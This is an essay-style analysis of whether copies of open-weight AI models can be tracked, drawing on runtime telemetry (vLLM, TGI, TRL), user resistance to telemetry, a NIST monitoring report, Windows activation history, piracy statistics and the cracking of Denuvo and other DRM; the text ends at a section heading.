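Cursor soon confirmed the story. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said it "was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the launch post. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that training as a second round of pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. When Cursor published the report, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the starting point in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

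Moonshot may have known from its business dealings that Cursor was a customer, whether or not it knew about Composer 2 in particular. This case therefore does not prove that Moonshot could not see its own model in a major product. In a statement of 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's users, however, did not know that the product used Kimi K2.5.

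A label that someone at Cursor had typed and left unchanged revealed the model's origin. Fynn joked about renaming it, and doing so would have defeated this kind of discovery. With a neutral name in the request, an outsider would have had to infer the origin from the model's answers. The case also makes it harder to say what counts as a copy. If three-quarters of the computing went into later training, Moonshot and Cursor could reasonably disagree about whose model a report should name.

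American politicians instead asked the companies. On 29 April 2026, two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives opened an inquiry into Anysphere and Airbnb over their use of Chinese models, which the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) describes as a risk to national security and cybersecurity. Airbnb was easy to find because its chief executive had publicly called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. By November, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, Anysphere had told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Inquiries like this work on companies with a head office and a reputation to protect, and they require somebody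 to suspect the company first.

### What serving software sends home

Some programs that run open models send regular messages to the programs' developers. One example is vLLM, an open-source program that organisations use to serve a model to many people at once. According to its *Usage Stats Collection*, vLLM collects anonymous data by default so that its engineers can see which hardware and settings are common.

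The sample message in the documentation describes a machine rented from Google Cloud, with 24 processor cores, about 101 gigabytes of memory and two NVIDIA L4 chips. It also gives the vLLM version, some settings and the model's architecture, "OPTForCausalLM", but no prompts or model name. The architecture is only the general design, so an original release, a fine-tuned version and a version with its safeguards removed would normally have the same label.

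The source code of vLLM (version 0.19.0) shows how the reporting works:

1. When the program starts, it creates a random identifier, gathers the details of the machine and sends them to the project's server.
2. Every ten minutes after that, it sends a short message with the same identifier and the time, which tells the maintainers that the program is still running. A server that stays on all day sends about 144 of these.
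3. If a message cannot get through, vLLM carries on and notes the failure only in a log for programmers.

This is close to the reporting that a developer might want, but it is useless for counting copies of a model. The identifier is new each time the program starts, so a server that restarts five times in a day looks like five servers. A machine without a network connection works normally but never appears in the reports. The messages also go to the maintainers of vLLM, who have no particular reason to pass them to Moonshot or Google and could tell them only that somebody was running a certain type of model.

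A user can turn the reports off in a few seconds by setting any one of three environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) or by creating an empty file called do_not_track in vLLM's configuration folder. vLLM also saves a copy of each report on the user's disk, where the user can read it.

Some users may turn off vLLM's usage reports without deciding to. Red Hat sells a packaged version of vLLM to businesses, and the example command in its *vLLM server arguments* includes the setting that stops the reports. The command also passes the user's Hugging Face access token to vLLM and leaves the connection to Hugging Face on. A business that copies the command therefore sends vLLM's developers no report of its hardware, but Hugging Face can still see which account is downloading which model.

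Text Generation Inference, a serving program from Hugging Face, reports usage only when it runs inside Docker, a popular system for packaging software with everything it needs. It then sends a message at startup and shutdown and a signal every 15 minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. Ray's *Usage Stats Collection* promises that users of Ray, a system for spreading work over many machines, will always be able to disable its reports.

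TRL, a Hugging Face library for fine-tuning models, sends a report when someone starts to make a derivative. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, it sends one message each time a program sets up a training run. The message gives the model's architecture if the design is publicly known, and otherwise the word "other". The maintainers can learn that someone has begun training a Llama-type model, but not which one or whether the run produced a new model.

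The vLLM documentation doesn't give the share of installations that stay visible to the maintainers. The maintainers can't work it out from the messages they receive, because a server that has stopped reporting looks the same to them as one that doesn't exist. They would need an independent count of everyone who runs the program, and no such count exists for software that anyone may copy.

### How users respond to telemetry

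Makers of other open-source software have met strong resistance to even modest proposals to collect usage data. Muse Group took over Audacity, a free audio editor, in 2021, and in May its developers proposed collecting usage statistics from users who agreed to it, through services from Google and the Russian company Yandex. The reaction was so hostile that Muse Group dropped the plan within weeks and kept only error reports and a check for updates. A new privacy notice in July set off more protest, with headlines that called Audacity spyware. Some developers responded by starting forks, independent versions built from the same code.

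The dispute over Go, a programming language developed at Google, was calmer but ended in much the same way. In February 2023 Russ Cox, who then led the project, proposed that Go's tools send anonymous statistics unless the user turned this off. He had designed the system to collect very little and to publish everything it collected. Many users objected to the default, and Cox changed the proposal to make uploading opt-in. The version released in 2024 keeps the counts on the user's own machine and uploads them only with permission.

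Microsoft publishes most of the source code of Visual Studio Code, its free code editor, under a permissive licence, but the version that people download from its site has separate terms and reports usage data. Some users avoid this reporting by using VSCodium, a volunteer project that builds the editor from the public code with the telemetry disabled. They can download the finished editor, so they need no technical skill and don't have to find any settings. The same could happen to any open-source runtime that began to report on models, and much faster if the reporting were compulsory.

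Go's maintainers can manage with opt-in reports because they want averages. Estimating a share p with an acceptable error e takes n = z²p(1 − p)/e² reports, where z is a constant set by the desired confidence level. For 99% confidence (z ≈ 2.58) and an error of one percentage point, they need about 16,600 reports in the worst case of p = 0.5, whether there are a hundred thousand users or ten million. The formula assumes a random sample, which volunteers are not, but a rough answer may be good enough to decide which old feature to drop.

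Developers can use sampling to estimate how common a type of model is, but not to find a particular copy. A developer could use a sample of 16,600 servers to estimate quite precisely what proportion use a given architecture, and still learn nothing about the one server that a criminal is running. The systems that users have tolerated mostly take samples, use random identifiers and can be turned off. A register of copies would need a stable identifier for each copy and as few gaps as possible. These are the features that users objected to most or that the projects left out to reassure them.

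### What people who monitor AI systems are missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues from the US government's standards agency, NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, companies and universities. It lists the difficulty of capturing the effects of open-weight models as a separate barrier to monitoring. One participant said, "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract." The papers reviewed gave similar reasons, mainly that there may be no central organisation able to monitor the models and that reviewing how others use a model costs money every year.

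The document lists problems but doesn't measure them. The workshop quotations come from notes, and the speakers are anonymous. Still, it helps show which complaints are specific to open weights, and many aren't. According to earlier research on model transparency that Rao and colleagues cite, developers in general don't know how customers use a model unless the company that deploys it monitors use and passes the information on. Workshop participants also described employers who cannot tell which AI services their staff use on personal devices.

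Privacy came up as an obstacle to any monitoring. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing even where the law allows it. One participant asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment with no outside connection.

The workshops also did not settle who should do the monitoring or who could act on the results. The developer is an obvious candidate for a closed model, but information about an open model is split among the hosting platform, the makers of the runtime and the business that runs the model, each of which collects it for its own purposes.

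## How well have software activation schemes kept track of copies?

Long before anyone released a language model, many makers of commercial software tried to keep track of copies by having each one check in with the company. Microsoft's experience with Windows is among the best documented. Microsoft had advantages that the developer of an open-weight model lacks. It writes the operating system, so it controls the code that does the checking, and it can put a different key in every box. If a kind of reporting worked poorly for Windows, it would probably work worse for open weights.

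### Activating a copy of Windows XP

Microsoft made activation a standard part of Windows with Windows XP in 2001. The target was "casual copying", in which people install one purchased copy on several computers, and which by some estimates made up as much as half of all piracy. Microsoft's technical notes describe what happened with a boxed copy from a shop:

1. The customer typed in the product key, a 25-character code that came with the disc. Windows derived a product ID from it, which was unique to that copy.
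2. Windows read ten details of the machine, such as the graphics card, the hard drive and the network adapter's address. It put them through a one-way calculation called a hash and kept only a few bits of each result, which together made an eight-byte summary of the hardware.
3. Windows sent the product ID and the summary to Microsoft's server over an encrypted connection. Customers could also phone Microsoft and read out a 50-digit number.
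4. The server returned a certificate with Microsoft's digital signature, which stops anyone from forging or altering it. Phone customers typed in a 42-digit reply instead.
5. At each login, Windows compared the current hardware with the hardware at activation, and it asked the customer to activate again if too much had changed. On a desktop PC, this took six changes if the network adapter was still the same, and four, counting the adapter, if it was not.
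6. A customer who had not activated after 30 days could no longer start Windows normally.

Microsoft deliberately kept the hardware summary vague to protect privacy. A processor's serial number was 96 bits long, but Windows kept only six bits of its hash, enough for 64 different values. Manufacturers were selling over 100 million PCs a year at the time. *Inside Windows Product Activation*, an independent analysis from 2001, concluded that the scheme was less of a problem than many had expected, partly because many different components would give the same value.

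Because the summary alone could not identify a machine, Microsoft relied on the key in the box to tell copies apart. Its server automatically accepted four activations a year on substantially different hardware, and after that the customer had to phone. Open weights normally come without a comparable key.

### Copies that never had to activate

Many copies of Windows XP never went through these steps. Microsoft expected manufacturers to activate Windows on over 80% of new PCs before the PCs reached customers. Some manufacturers did this by tying Windows to information in the PC's start-up software, without sending Microsoft a message. Large customers such as companies and universities could buy volume licences, which let them use one product key on any number of machines with no activation or hardware check. Microsoft therefore chose to accept incomplete activation records from the start,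 because its biggest customers did not want to activate thousands of PCs one at a time.

The volume licences also became the main source of unlicensed copies. In an August 2002 bulletin, reprinted in *Technical Details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP* (Schulman, 2002), Microsoft said most pirated copies used one of two volume-licence keys. Neither key had been in normal use at a customer's site. Microsoft responded with Service Pack 1, a large update that would not install on a machine with either of the matching product IDs. The update checked the ID on the user's own PC and sent Microsoft nothing. Microsoft also changed Windows Update, its online update service, to compare a hash of each visitor's key with a list of about a billion valid ones.

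Blocking two keys did not solve the problem for long. Computerwoche's *Microsoft defends WGA* reports that Alex Kochis, who ran a later Microsoft programme for checking copies, wrote in 2006 that 48 million copies, about 80% of those that failed the check, used stolen volume keys. One key from an American university had turned up on more than a million PCs in China.

Microsoft presumably knew about those PCs because they had gone through its check. It could tell which customer the key had come from, how many machines used it and roughly where they were. But it could not tell from the key who was using the machines, since the university had nothing to do with them. Similarly, the account used to download a gated model does not show who is running copies of it.

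### The dispute over daily contact

In July 2005 Microsoft launched Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA), the programme that Kochis ran. One part, WGA Validation, checked whether a copy was genuine when its user sought downloads from Windows Update or Microsoft's Download Center. Another part, WGA Notifications, displayed reminders on PCs that failed this check. Microsoft first tried the reminders in Norway and Sweden in November 2005, and by 30 May 2006 it had extended the trial to all its major markets.

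A week later Lauren Weinstein, who moderated a mailing list about privacy, noticed that his own PCs were contacting Microsoft every time they started, even with automatic updates switched off. He described this on 6 June in PRIVACY Forum's *Windows XP update may be classified as* (2006). All his copies were legitimate and had passed the test. He found no mention of the contact in Microsoft's descriptions of the tool, and he saw no reason why Microsoft would "need to know" when a PC started once it had established that the copy was valid.

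Two days later Microsoft (2006) explained that the software was looking for a new settings file, which let the company change how often reminders appeared or switch them off during the trial. It said it received only standard server logs. It called its failure to tell customers "an oversight", denied that WGA was spyware and promised to reduce the check to once every 14 days. On 27 June Microsoft (2006) removed the check altogether, rewrote the licence text to explain the program more clearly and published instructions for uninstalling the trial version. WGA Validation, which did send information about the PC, stayed in place. A lawsuit under anti-spyware laws was later dismissed.

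Microsoft's explanation is plausible, and the daily message seems to have contained much less information than the validation check that users had already accepted. But any message reveals a network address and a time. People were upset mainly because their PCs sent the messages without their knowledge, even after passing validation. An up-to-date register of model copies would need repeated contact like this, since a single message at installation can't show whether a copy is still running a year later.

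### When the servers gave the wrong answer

eWeek's *Microsoft Fixes Validation Issue that Withheld Vista Features* reports that Microsoft's servers began to reject genuine copies of Windows at about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on 24 August 2007. The company learned of the problem that evening from forum posts and calls to customer support. According to Microsoft's *Update on validation issues*, the service was working properly by about 11:15 the next morning, almost 20 hours after the trouble began. Microsoft counted fewer than 12,000 affected systems worldwide.

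Microsoft's *So what happened?* blames human error. Somebody accidentally put unfinished code on the live servers, which then rejected requests that should have passed. Staff reversed the change and fixed activation in less than half an hour. They assumed this had also fixed validation, and they lacked the monitoring to find out that it hadn't.

Windows Vista users whose copies failed the check lost some features, including the Aero visual design, optional updates and part of the Windows Defender security program. A message on the desktop told them their copy was not genuine. In a comment on Microsoft's post, a software consultant in Germany wrote that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his licence key, and that both were still angry with him.

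Microsoft had planned for breakdowns by letting a copy pass if it could not reach the servers. This did not help in August, because the servers were working but gave wrong answers. The default is sensible, since otherwise paying customers would fail the check whenever there was a network fault, but it also means that a copy that passes without an answer may or may not be licensed.

The total was only 12,000 systems because a PC had to run the check during those hours to fail it. Some genuine copies also failed on ordinary days. In January 2007 Microsoft put the rate of such false positives at less than half a percent, according to CRN's *Microsoft May Have Mistakenly Pegged A Half-Million As Pirates*. CRN calculated that this could mean 571,000 people, by assuming that 22.3% of the 512 million users who had validated since 2005 had failed and taking half a percent of the resulting 114 million.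 But the statement quoted in Softpedia's *In the last 18 months, 914,177 units of counterfeit Microsoft software* gives 22.3% as the failure rate for only the nearly 400 million validations in 2006. That makes about 89 million failures, of which at most 446,000 were false. Both figures count checks, and one PC could be checked several times.

### Softer penalties

Vista's original penalty was much harsher than the one users met that weekend. A copy that failed could enter a "reduced functionality mode", in which, according to CRN, only the web browser worked. In December 2007 Microsoft (2007) announced that it would drop this mode because of feedback from customers and partners. Failed copies would instead keep all their features and show repeated notices. Microsoft's *Taking the next step with Windows Vista SP1* confirms that Vista's first service pack made the change.

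Since Windows 8, unactivated copies have shown an on-screen reminder and blocked some appearance settings, but have otherwise worked normally. Microsoft now keeps better records of the copies that do activate. With Windows 10 and 11, its servers can store a licence record linked to the PC's hardware, and users can attach the licence to a Microsoft account. The record also helps customers, who don't have to find the key again when they reinstall Windows.

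### How much unlicensed software there is

If activation reduced copying, estimates of unlicensed software ought to show it. The most widely cited come from BSA, a trade association of software companies, which pays the market research firm IDC to produce them. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) gives these figures for PCs:

| Year | Unlicensed share, worldwide | United States | China | Value, worldwide |
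|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 42% | 19% | 77% | $63.5 billion |
| 2013 | 43% | 18% | 74% | $62.7 billion |
| 2015 | 39% | 17% | 70% | $52.2 billion |
| 2017 | 37% | 15% | 66% | $46.3 billion |

In 2007 Microsoft was citing a BSA estimate of 35% for the worldwide unlicensed rate, so the worldwide figure rose for some years before it fell. The rise does not show that activation had stopped working, because the worldwide rate depends heavily on where people buy PCs, and in 2017 emerging markets had an unlicensed rate of 61%. BSA attributes part of the fall between 2015 and 2017 to declining PC sales and about 60% to better compliance.

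Nobody counts unlicensed copies directly. According to BSA's *Methodology*, IDC estimates how many programs people installed in a year, subtracts the number they acquired legally and treats the rest as unlicensed. The unlicensed share of installed programs is r = 1 − S/(λN), where N is the number of PCs that received software, λ is the average number of programs on each, and S is the number of legal copies. IDC gets λ from surveys and calculates S by dividing the value of software sales by an average price.

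The result is sensitive to errors in λ. Suppose that 10 million PCs received software, that surveys put the average at five programs each, and that sales imply 32 million legal copies. The estimated rate is 1 − 32/50, or 36%. If the true average was 4.5 programs, the true rate is 1 − 32/45, or about 29%. An error of half a program per PC changes the estimate by seven percentage points, more than the worldwide decline in the rate between 2013 and 2017.

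*BSA Admits Canadian Software Piracy Rates Estimated* (Geist, 2009) found that BSA had reported a fall in Canada's software piracy rate from 33% to 32% without surveying anybody there that year, and called the Canadian figures guesses. A BSA representative replied in the comments that the method is "a model, not a scientific measurement". IDC pointed out that the survey was only one input, alongside data on PC shipments, software sales and prices. "Guess" is therefore too harsh, but the model can't establish that the rate fell by a single point.

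*On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* tested BSA's published piracy rates statistically. In 2003 BSA replaced its earlier consultant with IDC, which broadened the range of software covered. National rates fell by an average of 2.0 percentage points a year before the change and 1.1 afterwards. If the earlier trend had continued, the average across countries would have been about 45% in 2007, but BSA's figure was just over 55%. The paper also found signs that IDC had projected software use from national income for countries without a survey. It recommends using the statistics "with great caution".

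BSA's figures cannot show how much activation achieved, because they cover all kinds of PC software, including programs without activation, and BSA lists no activation records among its inputs. Microsoft's own evidence is more direct. In December 2007 it said that Vista's piracy rate was less than half of Windows XP's, judging by internal measures such as failed validations, though it admitted that such rates are hard to measure precisely. Vista was harder to copy, but the lower rate may also reflect that it was only about a year old and that many users probably got it with a new PC, normally with a licence. The comparison also leaves out any copy that never went through validation.

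### Who drops out of a count

This gap could be large. Microsoft's 22.3% failure rate was well below BSA's 35%, and Neowin's *22% of Windows Installs Pirated, 2.6Million of that Genuine?* attributed the difference to unlicensed users avoiding the check. BSA's figure covers all PC software, so comparing the two gives only a rough indication of avoidance. If both were right and described the same copies, an unlicensed copy would have been only about half as likely to validate as a licensed one. Avoidance on this scale is believable. According to Microsoft's *Follow up*, from July 2006, some users were surprised when their copies failed, but in many cases they had some idea that the software was not genuine or properly licensed. People who know or suspect this have a reason to avoid the check.

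Hidden copies would be much less likely to report than ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million copies of a model are running and that their owners are hiding 20,000 of them. The runtime sends a report by default. Of the ordinary copies, 95% report, and the rest are offline or have reporting turned off. Only 5% of the hidden copies report, because their owners were careless.

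| | Copies | Share that reports | In the count | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980,000 | 95% | 931,000 | 49,000 |
| Hidden | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 93.2% | 932,000 | 68,000 |

The count includes 93.2% of all copies but only 5% of the hidden ones. Hidden copies make up 2% of all copies but about 0.1% of those counted, so anyone who estimated their share from the reports would underestimate it almost twentyfold.

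The overall reporting rate depends little on the hidden copies. It would be 93.1% if none of them reported and 95.1% if they all did. Improving the software so that 99% of ordinary copies reported would raise the rate to 97.1%, but the same 19,000 hidden copies would still be missing. A real developer would not know the 93.2% figure, because it would have no independent total to compare the count with.

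Reports could still help an investigator who had found a copy by other means. If the copy was missing from the register, the chance that its owner was hiding it would rise from 2% to about 28% (19,000 out of 68,000). That would justify a closer look, but most of these owners would have worked offline or turned off the reports for privacy.

### What brings a copy back to a server

Activation is a one-time check of a program that is already complete on the user's disk. It can only stop the program from running, and because the user controls the machine, they can try to remove the check. Users have to request updates from a server, however, and each request also shows that the copy is still in use.

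Microsoft required WGA Validation for many downloads, and tens of millions of unlicensed copies failed the check in 2006. Many of their users must have wanted something from Microsoft enough to let their PCs contact it, whether or not they knew their copies were unlicensed. A one-time check at activation would have given Microsoft much less information, because a PC with a stolen volume key never had to activate.

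But Microsoft never withheld everything. Users who refused WGA Notifications kept getting critical security updates, and copies that failed validation in August 2007 could still download them. BSA says a recent malware attack in China reached an estimated 40,000 institutions and spread quickly through unlicensed computers that had not received patches. BSA presents this as a reason to buy licences, but it is also a reason to give patches to unlicensed computers, because an infected PC endangers other people's machines.

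Software tied to an online account is of little use without the provider's servers, which do part of the work or store the customer's files. The provider therefore sees its customers directly, as the maker of a closed AI model does. IDC estimated that by 2017 the cloud already delivered 22% of software functionality worldwide.

A downloaded model runs without a server and will work just as well in five years with no contact with its developer. Security patches are the strongest reason for Windows users to keep returning to Microsoft, but for a model they apply mainly to the runtime and come from the runtime's makers. A developer can fix a defect in a model by releasing new weights, and many users will want the improved version, but the new weights are also a complete file that one person can download and pass on to everyone else.

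Some additions to a model do need a server, such as the web search that an agent uses. But users can get web search from many companies, and a search company's records would identify the account but not necessarily the model making the requests. To make users dependent, as Microsoft did with updates, a developer would have to withhold something the model cannot run without, such as a decryption key. The weights would then no longer be open in the usual sense.

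## How long does copy protection last once people try to remove it?

Windows users had a reason to stay in touch with Microsoft, but somebody who buys a film on disc or a single-player game usually has no reason to contact the seller again, because the product keeps working anyway. Film studios and game publishers have therefore built copy protection, often called DRM, into the product itself, so that unlicensed copies won't play. A developer who wanted a released model to report its copies would be in a similar position. Every customer receives the protection, including a few who will try to remove it, and once one of them publishes an unprotected copy, everybody else can use it.

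### From DVD encryption to Denuvo

The table lists how long some well-known protections lasted, from the first sale of the product to the first successful public removal. The last four rows are about Denuvo, made by an Austrian company of the same name. Game publishers buy it to stop people from tampering with a game's other protections, such as the check that the player owns a licence.

| Protection | On sale | Removed | Time held |
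|---|---|---|---|
| CSS encryption, on DVDs | November 1996 | October 1999 | about 3 years |
| StarForce, on *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* | March 2005 | May 2006 | about 14 months |
| AACS encryption, on HD DVD films | Spring 2006 | December 2006 | about 9 months |
| Ubisoft's constant online check, on *Assassin's Creed II* for PC | March 2010 | April 2010 | about 6 weeks |
| Denuvo, on *Rise of the Tomb Raider* | January 2016 | August 2016 | about 6 months |
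| Denuvo, on *Resident Evil 7* | January 2017 | January 2017 | 5 days |
| Denuvo, on *Assassin's Creed Origins* | October 2017 | February 2018 | about 3 months |
| Denuvo, on some new games | Early 2026 | Day of release | none |

These cases are not quite comparable. DVD encryption covered a whole industry's discs, so they all lost protection when it was broken after three years, whereas most of the Denuvo rows cover a single game. These are also famous cases, and protection on games that no one wanted to copy doesn't get news coverage.

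How long a protection lasts depends partly on how many people are trying to remove it. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, noted that DVD encryption was broken very soon after compression, storage and bandwidth had improved enough for people to share films online. Other protections typically lasted for months or years, but few people wanted the material they covered, and it was also on sale without protection. The fact that a protection lasted a long time is therefore weak evidence that it was strong.

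Ubisoft's online check is the closest of these to compulsory reporting, because the game needed a constant connection to the company's servers. The check lasted about six weeks. In the first few days, an attack on those servers locked out some paying customers.

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Denuvo might protect a PC game for half a year or for less than a week, and the publisher could not tell in advance which it would be. In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (*Entertainment Computing*, published online 2024), William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, used this unpredictability to estimate what the protection is worth.

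He studied 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. Publishers rarely disclose sales of individual games, so, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he instead combined the number of new Steam reviews with the average number of active players, using the player counts only for single-player games. He then estimated how far these figures fell when a crack (an unauthorised patch that removes the protection) appeared.

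The comparison works only if cracks arrive roughly at random. If the most popular games were cracked first, a drop in their sales might reflect the normal decline of a hit, and the games that were still protected would make a poor control group. Volckmann looked for traits that predicted an early crack and found none. Price and user ratings didn't matter, according to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, and TechSpot adds genre and style of play to the list. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* mentions in passing that this holds only for games that interested cracking groups. A game that stayed protected because no group was interested in it is a poor comparison for one cracked in its first week.

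WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less than it would have with Denuvo intact. The loss is about 5% if the crack arrives after six weeks, and close to zero after twelve.

Press reports disagree about the averages. KitGuru writes that a crack cost about 19% of revenue in each week, and heise that revenue over the first twelve weeks was 15% lower on average, with a median of 20%. TechSpot describes the 15% as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected, which matches Volckmann's abstract as quoted by TweakTown. The abstract gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% across his sample, so both figures are revenue that publishers kept because of Denuvo. The 19% is a loss per week, and the 20% for a crack in release week is a loss over a game's whole life.

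The numbers are fairly consistent with each other. Let d be the share of each week's revenue that a crack takes away, treated as constant for simplicity, and R(t) the share of a game's lifetime revenue that is still to come when the crack appears in week t. The total loss is then d × R(t). At release R = 1, so the loss is about 19%, close to the published 20%. A 5% loss from a crack that appears after six weeks implies R = 0.05/0.19, or about 26%, and by week twelve almost no revenue is left to lose.

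Copy protection saves a publisher the 20% it would have lost to a crack in release week, minus whatever it did lose. The saving is the full 20% if the protection holds for three months, 15% if it is broken after six weeks and nothing if it is broken at once. A median saving of 20% therefore suggests that at least half of the games stayed protected until nearly all their sales were over, while a minority of early cracks pulled the mean down to 15%.

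On this reading, the decline from 20% to zero mostly reflects when games sell. A crack in week twelve seems to be just as effective as one in week one, but by week twelve nearly everyone who was going to buy the game has done so.

The weakest part of the study is its use of reviews and player counts in place of sales. If the ratio of reviews to sales stays the same, a 19% fall in reviews means a 19% fall in sales, and Volckmann doesn't need to know the ratio. But the ratio may change when the crack appears. Players who switch to a free copy may be the ones who would have written the most reviews, in which case the fall in reviews would exaggerate the fall in sales. Player counts have a similar problem, since they measure how many people are playing in a given week, and a large update can bring back thousands who bought the game long ago. Neither measure shows the price that anyone paid, and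 games often get cheaper within months.

Opinions about Denuvo could also distort the reviews. RSM's *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet* cites a Rotterdam School of Management study suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than those without it. Volckmann used the number of reviews, not their scores, but buyers who post only to complain about Denuvo would raise that number too. These objections make the exact percentages doubtful but weaken the general pattern less, since it mainly requires that games earn most of their money early, which few publishers would dispute.

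Industry practice fits this pattern. The independent developer Rami Ismail told PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016) that copy protection exists to "convince people to not wait for the crack, not to stop piracy". Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, given its technical side effects and unpopularity. TechSpot notes that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix often remove Denuvo some months after launch. The James Bond game 007 First Light dropped it in July 2026, two months after release, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026).

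### Denuvo in 2026

The games Volckmann studied all came out before 2023, and Denuvo has since done much worse. At the end of 2025 pirates developed a bypass that leaves Denuvo in place but makes it ineffective. In early 2026 a wave of these bypasses let them play protected games on the day of release, according to Van der Sar in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, an article on the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak.

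Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) reports that on 27 April a Reddit list of Denuvo-protected games still awaiting a crack or bypass reached zero. Pirates keep this list, and it excludes games that need a connection to a server, so "completely defeated" applies only to games that can run offline. Some players also refuse to use the bypass because it gives a stranger's software deep access to their PC.

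Within days there were reports of a countermeasure. According to VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*, the publisher 2K and Denuvo had added an online check to NBA 2K25, NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns. Each game's authorisation expires after 14 days, and the game then won't load until the player goes online to get a new one. A player who takes a handheld PC on a train after two weeks away from the game may find that it won't start.

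This is close to the reporting a model developer might want. A copy in constant use would have to contact the server about 26 times a year, so the company would know to within two weeks which installations were active. According to VGC, Tom's Hardware judged that the bypass could not get past the check because the answer has to come from Denuvo's servers. But a passage of the same report, carried by Insider Gaming, adds that a full crack could still remove the check. The check therefore put 2K back where Denuvo was before the bypass, with each game protected until someone cracked it individually.

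Insider Gaming quotes a complaint that neither the Steam pages nor the licence agreement clearly disclosed the requirement, which applies even to people who only play alone. 2K could also add the check to games people already owned, because Steam games normally receive updates and players want those updates for other reasons.

Denuvo then filed a complaint in California on 14 September 2026 against an anonymous cracker known as voices38, whose cracks remove Denuvo from individual games and do not require users to lower their PC's security. Van der Sar reports that voices38 had published five cracks on one day earlier that month. The complaint lists 26 games, from FIFA 20 to Resident Evil Requiem. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relies on the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks. TorrentFreak knows of no earlier case in which Denuvo sued a cracker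 in an American court. According to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), Denuvo wants an order that would also cover future games. Voices38 had already cracked more games by the time Denuvo filed, and responded on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal."

*Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (Tagliaferri, 2026) reports that DenuvOwO, one of the names behind the bypass, closed down later in September, possibly because of the suit. Others continued to release cracks.

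Denuvo has not identified voices38. In October the court allowed it to demand records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar describes the results in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had only a deleted account with no email address, phone number or IP address. Reddit handed over nothing and raised eleven objections. Valve produced records for seven accounts that Denuvo had linked to voices38, each with a different email address. Billing names also differed, and billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. On 25 November, a few days after a new crack for Phantom Blade Zero appeared, Denuvo asked for another 90 days.

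Valve has much richer records than the list of accounts behind a gated model, because people have to pay for games, but Denuvo still doesn't have a person's name.

### When one unprotected copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues set out in 2002 why they expected copy protection to keep failing. (They were giving their own opinions and not Microsoft's.) They called the networks through which people share copies "the darknet", a term that covered everything from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends, and their argument starts from three assumptions:

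1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed product will have it in a form that they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. If a million people receive a protected film, the protection has to withstand the most skilled of them, because the rest only need to find the copy that one person has made. Protection that defeats 99.99% of the million would still leave a hundred people who can get past it.

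They also distinguished protections by what happens after the first failure. In a weak scheme, what someone learns by defeating one copy can be used against every other copy, which they called "break once, break everywhere". Their prime example was DVD encryption. In a strong scheme, that knowledge is useless on the next copy. Denuvo has been somewhere between the two. Older cracks opened one game at a time, but the 2025 bypass spread quickly enough to empty the list of uncracked games within months. For a single product, though, the distinction hardly matters once an unprotected copy is circulating.

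The paper also describes when the argument fails. If people can share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection is highly effective, because each group would have to defeat it separately. Products sold to businesses are less at risk, because companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. File size also matters. In 2002 people could easily share songs, but only the very determined or very price-conscious would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. The paper predicts that the law will be fairly effective against large central sites, which have an operator to sue, and much less effective against friends who share among themselves.

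Volckmann estimated that a game kept about 80% of its revenue even when a crack appeared in release week. Most people still paid when they could get an unprotected copy, perhaps because they wanted updates and online play, feared malware, or thought piracy was wrong. This fits the Microsoft engineers' advice that companies should compete with the darknet on convenience and price instead of adding more protection. The engineers also thought a vendor would probably earn more from unprotected products, because protection makes the paid version worse than the free one. Volckmann's estimate, however, suggests that protection raises revenue in a game's first weeks.

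### What carries over to model weights

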